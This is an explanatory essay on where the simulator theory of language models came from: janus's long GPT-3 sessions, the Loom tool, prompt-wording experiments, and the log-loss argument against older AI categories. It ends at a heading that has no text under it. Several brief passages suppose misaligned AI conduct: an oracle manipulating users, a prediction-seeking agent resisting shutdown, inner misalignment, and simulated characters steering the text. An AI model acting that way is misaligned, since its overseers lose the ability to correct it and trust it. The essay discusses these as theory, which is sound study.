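# Hands-on experimentation with language models as a source of conceptual alignment frameworks

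## Language models, alignment concepts and the two claims at issue

Simulator theory and persona theory are two ways of thinking about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Simulator theory treats a language model as something like a set of rules for how a text unfolds, and the characters in the text as products of those rules, much as storms are products of physics. Persona theory holds that the helpful assistant that chatbot users talk to is one such character, made stable by further training. Both ideas have a following in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. People in the field often trace them to a few writers who spent hundreds of hours typing prompts into GPT-3, a model OpenAI introduced in 2020, rather than to the people who trained such models.

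Whether that history is right is a separate question from whether it holds any lesson about how people should do conceptual work on alignment, but it is easy to treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens. Given the prompt "The lighthouse keeper opened the door and saw", a model might assign 0.40 to "a", 0.20 to "the" and 0.05 to "nothing", and spread the remaining 0.35 over all the other tokens (the numbers are invented).

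That is all the model does in one step. To get a longer text, someone has to put a loop around it. The loop draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, adds that token to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. Say the draw is "nothing". The probabilities now shift: "but" and a full stop become likely, "ship" does not. After a few hundred turns of the loop there is a rollout, perhaps a ghost story. Had the draw been "a", the next might have been "man", and the same prompt would have led to a story about a visitor, with no change at all in the model. The probability of a whole rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

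$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a single unlikely choice near the beginning can lead to a quite different text.

Training uses the same probabilities, but on existing text. Engineers run the model over web pages, books and similar material, and at each position they adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the lighthouse example, the penalty is 0.92 if the author wrote "a" and 3.00 if the author wrote "nothing". The penalty measures only how well the model predicted the author's text, not whether that text was true or useful.

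A base model has had only this training. When people typed requests into the original GPT-3, which was a base model, it often produced more text that might follow such a request instead of doing what they asked. The blog Astral Codex Ten shows it failing to follow a plain instruction to write a poem about trees. Post-training is the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Its best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters score the model's answers and further training makes highly scored kinds of answer more probable. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had gone through this stage and would write the poem. It still produced text one token at a time, through the same loop, but post-training had changed the probabilities.

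The difference between base models and assistants matters for the history because most people have only used assistants, whereas the writers who worked with GPT-3 used a base model. Astral Codex Ten warns that a reader who takes ChatGPT as the standard case will not see what the simulator idea was meant to explain.

### Conceptual work and its older vocabulary

Conceptual alignment work is the search for categories, distinctions and arguments for thinking about whether AI systems will do what people intend. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, contrasts it with applied work, which tests such ideas by experiment. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines conceptual research as work that neither empirical feedback loops nor formal methods can easily evaluate. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do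 human-like philosophy*, he counts philosophy as only part of it. adamShimi's and Carlsmith's definitions cover much the same work, but on Carlsmith's definition that work is hard to test, so people will be tempted to judge a concept by who thought of it and how.

Some of this work can be done without using a model. The Alignment Research Center has described a method in which its researchers reject a proposed algorithm as soon as they can think of any plausible way it could eventually fail. This lets them rule out most proposals on paper and get through many ideas quickly. They acknowledge that with this method they may completely miss strategies that exploit some structure in realistic machine-learning models.

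Alignment as a field began this way, and on purpose. Its founders, among them the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, wanted a head start on systems that did not yet exist. The figure at the centre of their thinking was the agent. Around it Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), arranged four types, or "castes", of advanced AI:

- An agent is a system that chooses its actions so as to bring about a goal.
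- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next.
- A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives.
- A tool is a system whose designers did not intend it to show goal-directed behaviour.

The oracle, genie and sovereign entries follow the wording of *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter. The tool entry follows a definition that a participant quotes from the book in the group's next instalment, *Superintelligence 16*. The idea of the tool came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI* entry, his example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but does not drive. In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action that would maximise some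 quantity given the data. The tool then displays the result, whereas the agent carries out the action.

All of these categories describe a system's relationship to the people who use it. *Superintelligence 15* places them along two axes, the degree to which the AI acts on a set of preferences and the degree to which humans keep a say in what it does. Neither axis concerns how the system would be built or on what data. Bostrom thought that a system in any of the categories could more or less imitate the others, so that the categories differed as approaches to control but hardly at all in what their systems could ultimately do.

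The main dispute was over how much agency the seemingly harmless types of AI had. Yudkowsky argued that even an oracle needs goals, because finding a good answer means deciding what to think about and what information to gather. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, repeats Bostrom's worry that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. GPT-3 did not fit any of the categories well, as the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the September 2022 essay that proposed the simulator idea.

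Readers had wondered about the method well before that. In 2014, the reading group's guide asked participants how they felt about discussing things so far from existing in such detail. One answered that it was fine if the discussion was rigorous enough, since theorists had found the first notable quantum algorithms long before anyone built a notable quantum computer. Another replied that computer scientists in such cases have an exact model to reason about, such as the Turing machine, and that *Superintelligence* had nothing so fully specified. This commenter pictured a superintelligence as a chess program that searches a tree of moves, with some unspecified improvements. People who theorise about something that does not yet exist seem to borrow from whatever they have seen working.

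### The two claims

The historical claim is that simulator and persona theories came from extended informal interaction with GPT-3-era models.

The general claim is that conceptual alignment work needs practical familiarity more than machine-learning theory.

Practical familiarity with a model is the ability, gained through long use, to predict roughly what a prompt will produce and to change the prompt to get something else. Machine-learning knowledge means knowing how people train models and why training works, and being able to train, modify or probe them. Some kinds of this knowledge may be more useful than others to someone looking for concepts.

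The historical claim is about a small number of people over a few years. It may be true of the simulator idea and false of the persona idea, or true of parts of each. The general claim is comparative and covers a whole kind of work. A strong form of it is that nobody without long experience of models can do good conceptual work. A much weaker form is that most researchers would gain more from another month of prompting than from another month with a textbook. Evidence for the weak form may not support the strong one.

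Neither claim entails the other. An idea might come out of a seminar on probability, and the people in the seminar might still do better work after a month of using a base model. Conversely, even if these concepts came from use, it doesn't follow that conceptual work needs use. Philosophers of science have a standard tool for showing where this tempting inference fails.

### Discovery and justification

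*Values in Science* (Aufrecht, 2010) recounts that Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938 to separate how scientists actually arrive at theories from the rational reconstruction of those theories. Karl Popper made the separation sharper. He held that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether it is a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a matter for psychology and has no bearing on whether the idea is any good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery*, the usual reading today contrasts conceiving a theory with assessing its support, and the two can happen at the same time.

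Suppose someone prompts GPT-3 for months, notices that characters come and go in the text while the model stays the same, and so arrives at the simulator idea. They could defend it by arguing that the training penalty measures only how well the model matches text by a great many authors, so it doesn't favour the goals of any one of them. Someone who had never used GPT-3 could check that argument. In that case the historical claim would be true, but the justification for the idea would still come from machine-learning knowledge. Finding an idea by prompting also doesn't show that prompting was the only way to find it.

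How someone arrives at an idea may still matter. Many philosophers since the 1970s have rejected Popper's picture of new ideas as arriving in a flash, without a process of reasoning. Norwood Russell Hanson held that discovery has its own pattern of reasoning, in which someone meets a surprising phenomenon, sees that it would be unsurprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and so has good reason to develop that hypothesis. An anecdote that Astral Codex Ten takes from janus fits this pattern well. A user asked the model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. This would be surprising if the model were an oracle giving its best answers, but expected if it were continuing a text and the second text was about somebody clever.

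Hanson's critics replied that the pattern is too permissive, because several hypotheses will usually explain the surprise. The same is true of the anecdote. Sampling is random, so the good answer may have been luck, and a single pair of rollouts cannot rule this out. Running each prompt a few hundred times could, but that would be an experiment. Extended use of a model may well produce many surprises, and reasons to take a hypothesis seriously, without giving much reason to accept one.

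William Whewell argued in 1840 that the discoverer's preparation matters more than the event that sets off a discovery, which is "only the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed". On that view, hours with GPT-3 could have prompted simulator theory, but much of the preparation was already in place, perhaps including what the discoverers knew about training.

Philosophers still disagree about the value of the distinction between discovery and justification. Schickore's *Genres of justification* reports no agreement even on whether it is indispensable, irrelevant or harmful. The argument here relies only on the modest version, which holds that where an idea came from and what supports it are separate questions. Leplin adds that descriptions of how a community in fact received and judged an idea also belong on the side of discovery. Many alignment researchers adopted the simulator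 vocabulary, but that is part of its history and does not show that they were right to adopt it.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the historical claim is dated material written at the time: logs of prompts and rollouts, drafts, early posts, and remarks by the discoverers about what they were reading and building. Later recollections are weaker evidence. Even in famous cases, neat stories about how someone came to an idea deserve some suspicion. Hanson's main example was Kepler's discovery that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse, and scholars now widely agree that he got the history wrong. A text from before GPT-3 in which someone reaches the same concept by thinking about the training objective would count against the claim. So would a discoverer's published reasoning if its crucial steps depend on facts about training that no amount of prompting would reveal.

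Testing the general claim requires comparisons, which the simulator and persona theories alone cannot supply. People discuss these two because they caught on. Nobody has a list of the concepts that other heavy users of GPT-3 came up with and dropped, so we cannot tell how often long use leads to good ones. Whether the simulator idea is a success is also unsettled. Scott Alexander, writing sympathetically on Astral Codex Ten, was not sure that it gives any useful insight into alignment beyond what thinking directly about agents provides. Better evidence would come from comparing researchers who have much practical familiarity and little machine-learning knowledge with researchers who have the reverse, to see whose concepts predicted experimental results or still applied to new models.

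Bostrom and others writing about oracles and genies in 2014 had no powerful language model to use, and their categories also took no account of how a system might be trained. Either gap could explain why GPT-3 later failed to fit Bostrom's categories, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

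## What extended interaction with GPT-3 consisted of

In the summer of 2020, people without a developer account could use GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the start-up Latitude. The player types an action, such as "open the chest", and the model writes what happens next, in the role of the dungeon master who narrates the world in Dungeons & Dragons. janus, who proposed the simulator idea two years later, began experimenting with GPT-3 in this game.

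Most of what is known about janus's practice comes from janus's appendix to *Cyborgism*, a 2023 essay mostly by Nicholas Kees about using language models to extend human thinking. The appendix is an enthusiastic recollection from more than two years after the events, so it's better evidence of what janus did than of how well the practice worked.

janus was not entirely new to programs that write. In the simulator essay janus mentions earlier bots that ran on small recurrent networks and produced text one letter at a time. They were fun, and janus did not stop to ask what would happen if such bots kept getting better at prediction. A former housemate adds that janus had been studying optics as an amateur, setting up interference patterns in light and working out the mathematics again from scratch. The second detail is hearsay, but both are the sort of preparation that Whewell thought mattered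 more than the spark.

### From AI Dungeon to the Loom

janus soon dropped the game's turn-taking. The new routine was to set up a scene, often a "historical simulation" with real people in it, and let the model write with few interruptions, for hours a day. In the first month or two the results were chaotic. Historical scenes slid into science fiction or psychological horror, although the personalities of the historical figures often survived. That was partly janus's doing. When a continuation spoiled a character, janus asked for another one, cut it short or edited it.

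Asking for another continuation matters more than it may seem to, because the first attempt is often poor. Gwern's *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, written after a year of GPT-3, puts the model's good output at the level of "best of 20" and describes the other nineteen as ranging from mediocre to atrocious. Suppose, then, that one continuation in twenty is good. The chance of seeing at least one good continuation among $N$ is

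$$P = 1-(1-0.05)^N$$

which comes to 5 per cent for one continuation, 23 per cent for five, 64 per cent for twenty and 99 per cent for a hundred. At AI Dungeon's fifteen seconds or so per retry, twenty attempts took five minutes. Few players had the patience. According to Gwern, the typical newcomer typed something like "Hello, I am a human", found the result boring and left.

Often janus wanted to follow two continuations of the same passage, and the game could keep only one. janus copied the alternatives into linked documents, then into a diagramming app, and finally wrote a web app that operated many copies of AI Dungeon at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The stories improved so much that janus came close to believing that Latitude had upgraded the model. It had not. The improvement must have come from having more continuations to choose from and from janus's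 growing skill in choosing. (Players did have some reason for suspicion about which model they were using. In August 2020, the first reply in the game's custom mode came from GPT-2, GPT-3's much weaker predecessor.)

In one of these stories, a character broke off from a fight to describe a "Loom of Time". janus steered another branch towards an explanation, and the model produced an operating manual for the loom, with a user interface and advice to operators. janus did not credit the model alone, because janus's selections had guided the story and janus had been thinking about such a tool. Soon afterwards, janus got access to OpenAI's API, which lets programs send text directly to the model, and built the Loom.

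The intensive period lasted about six months. Two hours a day over that time would be roughly 360 hours, so the usual figure of "hundreds of hours" is plausible. janus later joined Conjecture, an alignment start-up, and wrote the simulator essay there. In the *Cyborgism* appendix, janus says that the essay's concepts came from this free exploration, though GPT-3 gave little direct help with writing it. This is about the most direct testimony the historical claim could have, but it is still a recollection.

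### A session with the Loom

The Loom stores text as a tree. Each node holds a passage, and the nodes below it hold alternative continuations of the text up to that point. The following session uses commands listed in socketteer's *loom*, the program's published code, but the story is invented.

1. The user types an opening: "Keeper's log, 3 November 1871. The lamp went out at two, though I had filled it." This becomes the root of the tree.
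2. The user asks for four continuations. The program sends the same text to GPT-3 four times and attaches the results as four children. In one, the keeper blames his assistant. In another, a ship signals from the dark. The third repeats the opening sentence, and the fourth turns into an advertisement for lamp oil.
3. The user steps through the four with the arrow keys, archives the repetition and the advertisement, bookmarks the ship and moves into the branch about the assistant.
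4. Halfway down, the paragraph goes flat. The user splits the node at that point, discards the rest, types "But the boy swore that" and generates four more continuations.
5. One of them is good except for a single word. The user clicks on the word, goes through the other tokens to which the model had given some probability, picks one and generates again from there.
6. An hour later the user returns to the bookmark and starts on the story of the ship. A map of the tree shows both stories, and a reading view shows either one as continuous prose.

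janus asked for fewer than five continuations on average, but for as many as a hundred when nothing good enough turned up. The next branching point was usually no more than a paragraph away. janus often typed only half a sentence or a single word and did most of the steering by choosing. A choice among four equally likely continuations supplies two bits of information, and a choice among a hundred supplies between six and seven. Over several hundred paragraphs, that is a good deal of control for someone who has hardly written anything, and it also means that the finished text reflects the user's taste as well as the model.

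The largest tree janus made this way is about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch is about 300 pages, or about 3 per cent of the total.

Two pieces of writing from the period treat the tree as the natural way to think about a language model's output. In *Multiversal views on language models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) call such models "multiverse generators" and report on developing and testing a GPT-3 writing interface built on that idea. In an essay, Gwern points out that a game like AI Dungeon shows the player one branch and hides the others, and proposes a shared game in which players pick from stored continuations and vote the good ones up.

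### The heavy users and the GPT-3 paper

In the paper introducing GPT-3, OpenAI tested the model mainly on short tasks with right answers, such as translating a sentence, answering a question or supplying a missing word. Each prompt described the task and included either no solved examples (zero-shot), one, or several (few-shot). Scores rose with the number of examples, which OpenAI presented as the model learning the task from them.

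janus wrote in the simulator essay that most of their own use of GPT-3 had consisted of open-ended processes that stayed continuous for up to hundreds of pages. Free-form text as such was nothing unusual. The same essay cites OpenAI's finding that most users of the API generated it. The unusual thing was the length.

The blogger nostalgebraist, also pseudonymous, called GPT-3 a "disappointing paper" and later explained that this was no criticism of the model. nostalgebraist compared the paper to a report by scientists who discover a superintelligent alien and say only that it scores about 100 on an IQ test when drunk and in the middle of eight games of chess. The complaint was that no test had put a language model in a situation where its training favored performing as well as it could. For example, after a clumsily worded exam question, the most likely next token may belong to a wrong answer.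 Gwern and janus made similar complaints. janus attributed the agreement to the three writers' intensive first-hand experience, which may be right, but janus also quotes both of the others, so these are not three independent findings.

Other people were also experimenting with GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found little formal research on prompting in ordinary language, so they turned to blogs and social media. They considered Gwern's survey the most comprehensive. Gwern had used GPT-3 to write fiction, poetry and parodies and to clean up text from PDF files. Zachary Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid had improved its mathematics by leading it through problems one step at a time in dialogue. KaryoKleptid did this in AI Dungeon.

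Researchers now call the general technique chain-of-thought prompting. janus claims that heavy users understood it in 2020, two years before it was widely recognised. Posts from 2020 by Robertson and KaryoKleptid support this, at least for the basic trick. The posts are better evidence than any recollection for the claim that people who spent long enough with the model could get ahead of published research.

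Sabeti (2020), in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, drew a general rule from the same kind of experience. He ran four slightly different story prompts five times each to show how much the quality of the output varied, and argued that when GPT-3 fails at a task, this proves only that the prompt didn't work. The rule is a useful corrective to the short tests, but applied without limit it would make it impossible to show that a model lacks a particular ability, since there is always another prompt to try.

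### What a change of prompt did to the scores

Reynolds and McDonell tested the heavy users' complaint quantitatively. They suspected that GPT-3 could already do the task and that solved examples mostly specified which task to do. If so, a well-worded prompt with no examples should do about as well as one with many.

They tested French-to-English translation on two of the smaller GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API, Babbage and Curie. They scored the translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. Their "simple colon" prompt was the label "French:", the French phrase, and then the label "English:". Their "master translator" prompt said that a masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English. They also reran OpenAI's own prompts for comparison.

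| Prompt | Solved examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| OpenAI's prompt, rerun | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Simple colon | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. On Curie, the colon prompt with no examples beat OpenAI's ten-example prompt by 5.4 points. On Babbage, it scored 1.6 points lower than OpenAI's, but the master translator prompt beat OpenAI's on both models.

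The results don't show that examples are useless, because OpenAI had published scores of 36.4 and 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than any of Reynolds and McDonell's own prompts reached on what they took to be the same two models. They also couldn't fully reproduce OpenAI's figures, possibly because the API had changed in the meantime. With one example, Curie scored 24.1 in their tests, compared with OpenAI's published 31.4. The comparison covered only one task because they lacked the time and money for more.

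GPT-3's failed outputs are more revealing than its average scores. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, it often didn't try to translate, and instead added another sentence in French or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in. Both are reasonable ways to continue a document. The colon prompt scored lower with one example than with none for a similar reason, as the model tended to treat the example and the new phrase as parts of one continuing story. Anyone who had watched GPT-3 continue stories for a few weeks would have recognised these failures at once, but someone who saw only the scores would think the model was bad at French.

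janus reported a related result in blog posts about sorting lists of numbers. GPT-3 did better when the prompt looked like a programming tutorial's demonstration of Python's `list.sort()` function, and few-shot prompts suited the task poorly. The idea was to write a document that would naturally continue with the right answer. In a tutorial, a correctly sorted list nearly always follows the call to the function. The result has not held up well on other models. A later attempt to repeat it on davinci-002, a newer OpenAI base model, mostly failed. That model sorted five-item lists almost perfectly whatever the prompt. Mixtral 8x7B, another base model, showed no meaningful differences between prompts in runs of a hundred trials each. The trick may have worked around a weakness that later models no longer had.

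Some of the early demonstrations were weaker than they looked. To show how a prompt can make GPT-3 reason in steps, Reynolds and McDonell print its answer when asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x·x. After the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", GPT-3 produced some working and correctly noted that f(3) is 9, but concluded that the answer is 27 instead of 81.

### What long texts showed

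In long texts written with GPT-3, the apparent speaker constantly turned into somebody else. A question-and-answer test ends too soon to show this. janus describes characters with plans and opinions who disappeared when the scene changed, while the same model then wrote others with quite different aims. Several characters could be present at once, and the model would write a villain's downfall as readily as his success. Observations like these suggested a distinction between the characters and the simulator, the rule by which the text evolves.

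Some of the instability came from GPT-3's short context window. The model could take in only about two thousand tokens at a time, a few pages, and anything earlier had no effect on its probabilities. Gwern mentions AI Dungeon characters who changed sex in the middle of a scene, which may have happened only because the relevant sentence had dropped out of range. A character leaving because the chapter has ended, by contrast, is evidence about how the model continues stories. A single session would not always make clear which kind of change had occurred.

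If the model had access to only the last few pages at any point in janus's 300-page branch, much of the continuity must have come from janus, who kept the continuations that fitted. Gwern expected the players of the proposed shared game to do the same and so "serve as the long-term memory".

Long use also taught people that GPT-3's apparent ability depended on who it was writing as. Reynolds and McDonell give the example of a user who wants thorough explanations and to be told about any mistakes. If the prompt states these wishes outright, GPT-3 might write a comic dialogue in which its character says the user is wrong every time and grows increasingly exasperated. A scene between a teacher and a student works more reliably because it already implies the wanted behaviour. Asking for an expert did not always produce one. In another of their prompts, a machine summons the person best qualified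 to answer a question about aligning advanced AI. In GPT-3's continuation, the machine summoned Elon Musk, and the narrator remarked that he had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist.

Other regularities appeared only when someone ran the same prompt many times. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* reports that janus asked two models for a random number, using the same sampling settings. The original GPT-3 gave varied answers, some of them not numbers. InstructGPT, a version further trained on human feedback, almost always gave 63. Someone who asked only once would not have noticed this, because a single reply of 63 looks random.

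The strangest pattern was that characters remarked on flaws in their own world. According to janus, this happened most often after the model had made a mistake. If a woman in a Victorian story takes out a mobile phone, for example, the phone becomes part of the prompt, and the model has to continue a text in which Victorians have phones. A human author who wrote such a text would probably be writing about a dream or a simulation, so the characters begin to wonder aloud whether they are in one. In the most elaborate story of this kind, a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, a professor lectures on magical books that hold many possible plots at once. Scott Alexander calls the story a "rigged demo" because janus chose among branches throughout and Alexander then quoted the best parts.

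Even without steering, GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase and then broke out of the loop by remarking that the text was an example of a language model's output. The remark was correct, but GPT-3's training data included web pages that discussed GPT-2 and quoted its repetitive output, so a sentence about language models was likely to follow a loop. Someone who had seen only the model's rollouts and didn't know what was in its training data could easily have taken the remark for self-awareness.

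## The simulator concept, the argument for it and the dispute over it

By September 2022, janus had spent two years watching characters appear and vanish in GPT-3's text. "Simulators" uses the term "simulator" for whatever stays the same as the characters change.

### Simulators and simulacra

janus defines a simulator as a model trained to predict data through self-supervised learning, in which the data itself contains the correct answers. On a web page, for example, the correct prediction is the next token, so nobody has to label anything. The definition doesn't depend on the model's architecture, and the data could also be pixels, computer code or the states of a game. janus adds that a simulator can run forward in time, which a language model does through the sampling loop.

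A simulacrum is anything in the resulting text that a reader would pick out as a thing. It is usually a character, but it can also be a storm or a courtroom. In a later note, janus explains that the word can be used as flexibly as "thing", so a simulated conversation is a simulacrum and so is each speaker in it. If Yudkowsky appears as a character in one scene but not in the next, the simulated Yudkowsky has ended, although the text continues.

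janus takes the distinction from physics. The same laws of physics govern a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it, and nobody concludes from the failure that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. Yet people do say that GPT-3 got a question wrong, and treat the failure of one prompt as a limit of the model.

Conway's Game of Life, another of janus's comparisons, is simpler than physics. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One five-cell pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, although the rule does not refer to gliders or movement. An observer might say loosely that a glider is heading for the corner, but it would be odd to attribute that goal to the rule.

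| | State | Rule | Things that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Life | A grid of live and dead cells | The neighbour counts | Gliders |
| Physics | An arrangement of matter | The laws of physics | Rocks, people |
| Base model | The text so far | Next-token probabilities and a random draw | Characters, storms |

The analogy is imperfect, as janus acknowledges. The grid in the Game of Life contains the complete state of its world, but a page of a story leaves out almost everything about the world it describes. The model has to treat the text as partial evidence, and a detail such as the colour of the keeper's coat stays undecided until the text specifies it. A model's parameters also store many facts, whereas the laws of physics contain no exam answers. What a character knows therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt, and the exam comparison somewhat understates the model's role.

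To test the name, janus had a GPT model continue a glossary that already defined agents, oracles, genies and tools. The model's entry for "simulator" described a system that optimises only for realism. This is decent evidence that the word conveys the intended idea to readers, but it is not evidence that the idea is correct.

### Why the training penalty rewards honest probabilities

The claim that a base model aims at realism and at nothing else rests on the penalty that engineers use in training, which they call log-loss:

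$$\text{loss} = -\ln q(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token the author wrote, and $q(x)$ is the model's probability for it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the web pages containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30 per cent with "Sydney" (the figures are invented). A model that gives "Canberra" probability $q$ and "Sydney" the rest will on average incur a loss of

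$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

| Probability given to "Canberra" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest at exactly 0.7, where the derivative, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero. More confidence helps a little on the pages that have "Canberra" and costs a lot on those that have "Sydney". The same holds for any number of tokens and any true probabilities $p$, because the average loss splits into two parts:

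$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$, which is 0.61 in the example, measures how unpredictable the data are, and no forecast can reduce it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the forecast and the data. It is 0.15 at a forecast of 0.9, and zero only when the two agree. The penalty is therefore lowest when the forecast matches the data, and statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. A test that counts right answers lacks the property, since a model that always ranks "Canberra" first gets 70 per cent of these pages right whether it gives the word a probability of 0.7 or 0.9.

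If someone samples from the model at $q = 0.7$, three rollouts in ten will name Sydney as the capital. That makes the model a poor oracle but an accurate simulator of the people who wrote the pages. The model can do better only by using more of the context. On a page written by a geography teacher, for example, "Canberra" might deserve a probability of 0.99, and a model that picks up signs of the author's profession will lower its loss by assigning that probability.

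The formula shows where the loss is lowest, not how close a real model gets.

### The case against the older categories

In outline, janus's argument has five steps:

1. Training pushes a base model to match the next-token probabilities of its data, and rewards nothing else.
2. The data record people with a great many incompatible aims, as well as text that no one's aims explain, such as the year in a timestamp.
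3. A good predictor of such data can therefore continue a text about any of these people without having that person's aims itself.
4. Anyone can run the model forward, so it produces whole courses of events as well as single answers.
5. The best description of the model is therefore a rule for how texts unfold, and the aims belong to the characters.

janus supports the fifth step mainly by eliminating the alternatives. *Janus Simulators* tells the older types apart by what each would do about global warming. An agent sets about stopping it. A genie writes an angry letter to the coal industry when told to, and an oracle explains how best to stop the warming when asked. Given the sentence "How can we best stop global warming?", a base model might continue with a plan, but it might also continue with four more essay questions or with a forum post that calls the whole thing a hoax.

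A base model can produce goal-directed text, but the agent pursuing the goal is a character in the text rather than the model that was trained. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, training improved the same thing that tries to win. The philosopher David Chalmers noticed this difference soon after GPT-3's release and called the model "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents". janus adds that the people in the data seldom act in the best way for their own goals, and the model has to predict their blunders too. Anything can be described as maximising something, and janus objects that describing a base model this way doesn't help predict what it will write.

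The Canberra example shows how the model differs from an oracle, and the difference matters for prompting. Someone who thinks of the model as an oracle might prompt it for an article from the distant future that explains how alignment was solved. janus doubts that a model of finite power would do well on this, because a finished article presents its conclusions in an order in which nobody could have worked them out. A better prompt would start a text in which someone competent is still investigating the problem. If the investigator commits to an answer too early, the rest of the text tends to become rationalisation.

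janus discusses tools and genies more briefly. A tool such as Google Maps has one task to do well, whereas nobody trained GPT-3 for any particular task. A genie follows orders, which is one of many patterns in human text. janus's example of a genie, InstructGPT, is a poor one for this argument because OpenAI had trained it further on human feedback, so it was no longer a pure predictor.

Behaviour cloning, the remaining candidate, is the closest fit. It means training a program to reproduce a skill from records of someone using it. janus concedes that GPT is a case of this, but objects that the term suggests a single person whose behaviour the model copies. Almost no prompt that a user types has occurred in the training data, yet the model continues it anyway. The prompt also changes with every token, so it can't be a fixed setting that selects one person from a stock of clones. These are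 fair points about what the term suggests, but they don't show that it would be wrong to picture GPT as a cloned crowd, with the prompt as evidence about which member is writing.

### Prediction orthogonality and the missing incentive

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. janus derives a counterpart for predictors, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents pursuing any objectives, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The derivation assumes only that agents are predictable. For example, someone who can predict a chess master's moves can also predict a beginner's, and getting better at prediction doesn't make that person adopt either player's goals.

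The thesis is about what a model can do. Which characters actually appear depends on the data and the prompt. janus also makes the thesis conditional on the model being "inner-aligned", meaning that prediction is really what it has learned to do. This condition might not hold, because training can reward one thing and produce a system that pursues another, as long as the two coincide during training.

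Gwern had remarked that long-time users of GPT come to see it as an agent whose only concern is playing roles. To janus, this is like thinking of physics as an agent that only cares about obeying the laws of physics. It might seem a quibble over words, except that an agent that cared about predicting text would have reasons to do other things. It might write dull, repetitive text to make the next token easier to guess, or resist anyone who tried to switch it off. (After talking to Gwern, janus added that the remark had meant something subtler.)

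The reply is that a model's guesses during training don't change the text it has to predict later, so training never rewards a guess for making later text easier. Suppose the text is "The keeper opened the letter and wept", and the model, having read as far as "and", puts most of its probability on "and" again. The training program computes the penalty for "wept" and moves on to the next position, where the text still contains "wept". If the model's own output were added to the text instead, it could go on writing "and and and" and predict every word perfectly.

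A generative adversarial network, or GAN, doesn't meet this condition. In a GAN, one program generates images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. janus mentions a GAN for anime portraits whose characters always keep their hands out of sight. Hands are hard to draw, and the generator determines what its images contain, so training can favour leaving hands out. A language model in ordinary predictive training can't avoid difficult content this way, because the text it has to predict is already written.

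The premise holds only for predictive training. Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, scores the model's own rollouts, so the argument doesn't cover assistants. Even in predictive training, errors at later positions affect what the model learns to compute at earlier ones, so its computation at "letter" may partly help predict "wept". janus acknowledges this in a footnote. This effect makes the model's computation less short-sighted but doesn't reward the model for steering the text. A simulated character who realised what was going on might also try to steer the text.

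*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* disputes the premise by looking beyond a single training run. It argues that GPT's output goes onto the internet and affects the text from which its inputs come. This is true, and a later model may well train on that output. But this causal path doesn't create an incentive by itself, because the penalty in one training run doesn't depend on how the model's text will affect the next run's data. An incentive could appear over a series of models if developers kept those whose output had made the web easier to predict, though it would be weak and would act slowly.

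### A story with opposed characters

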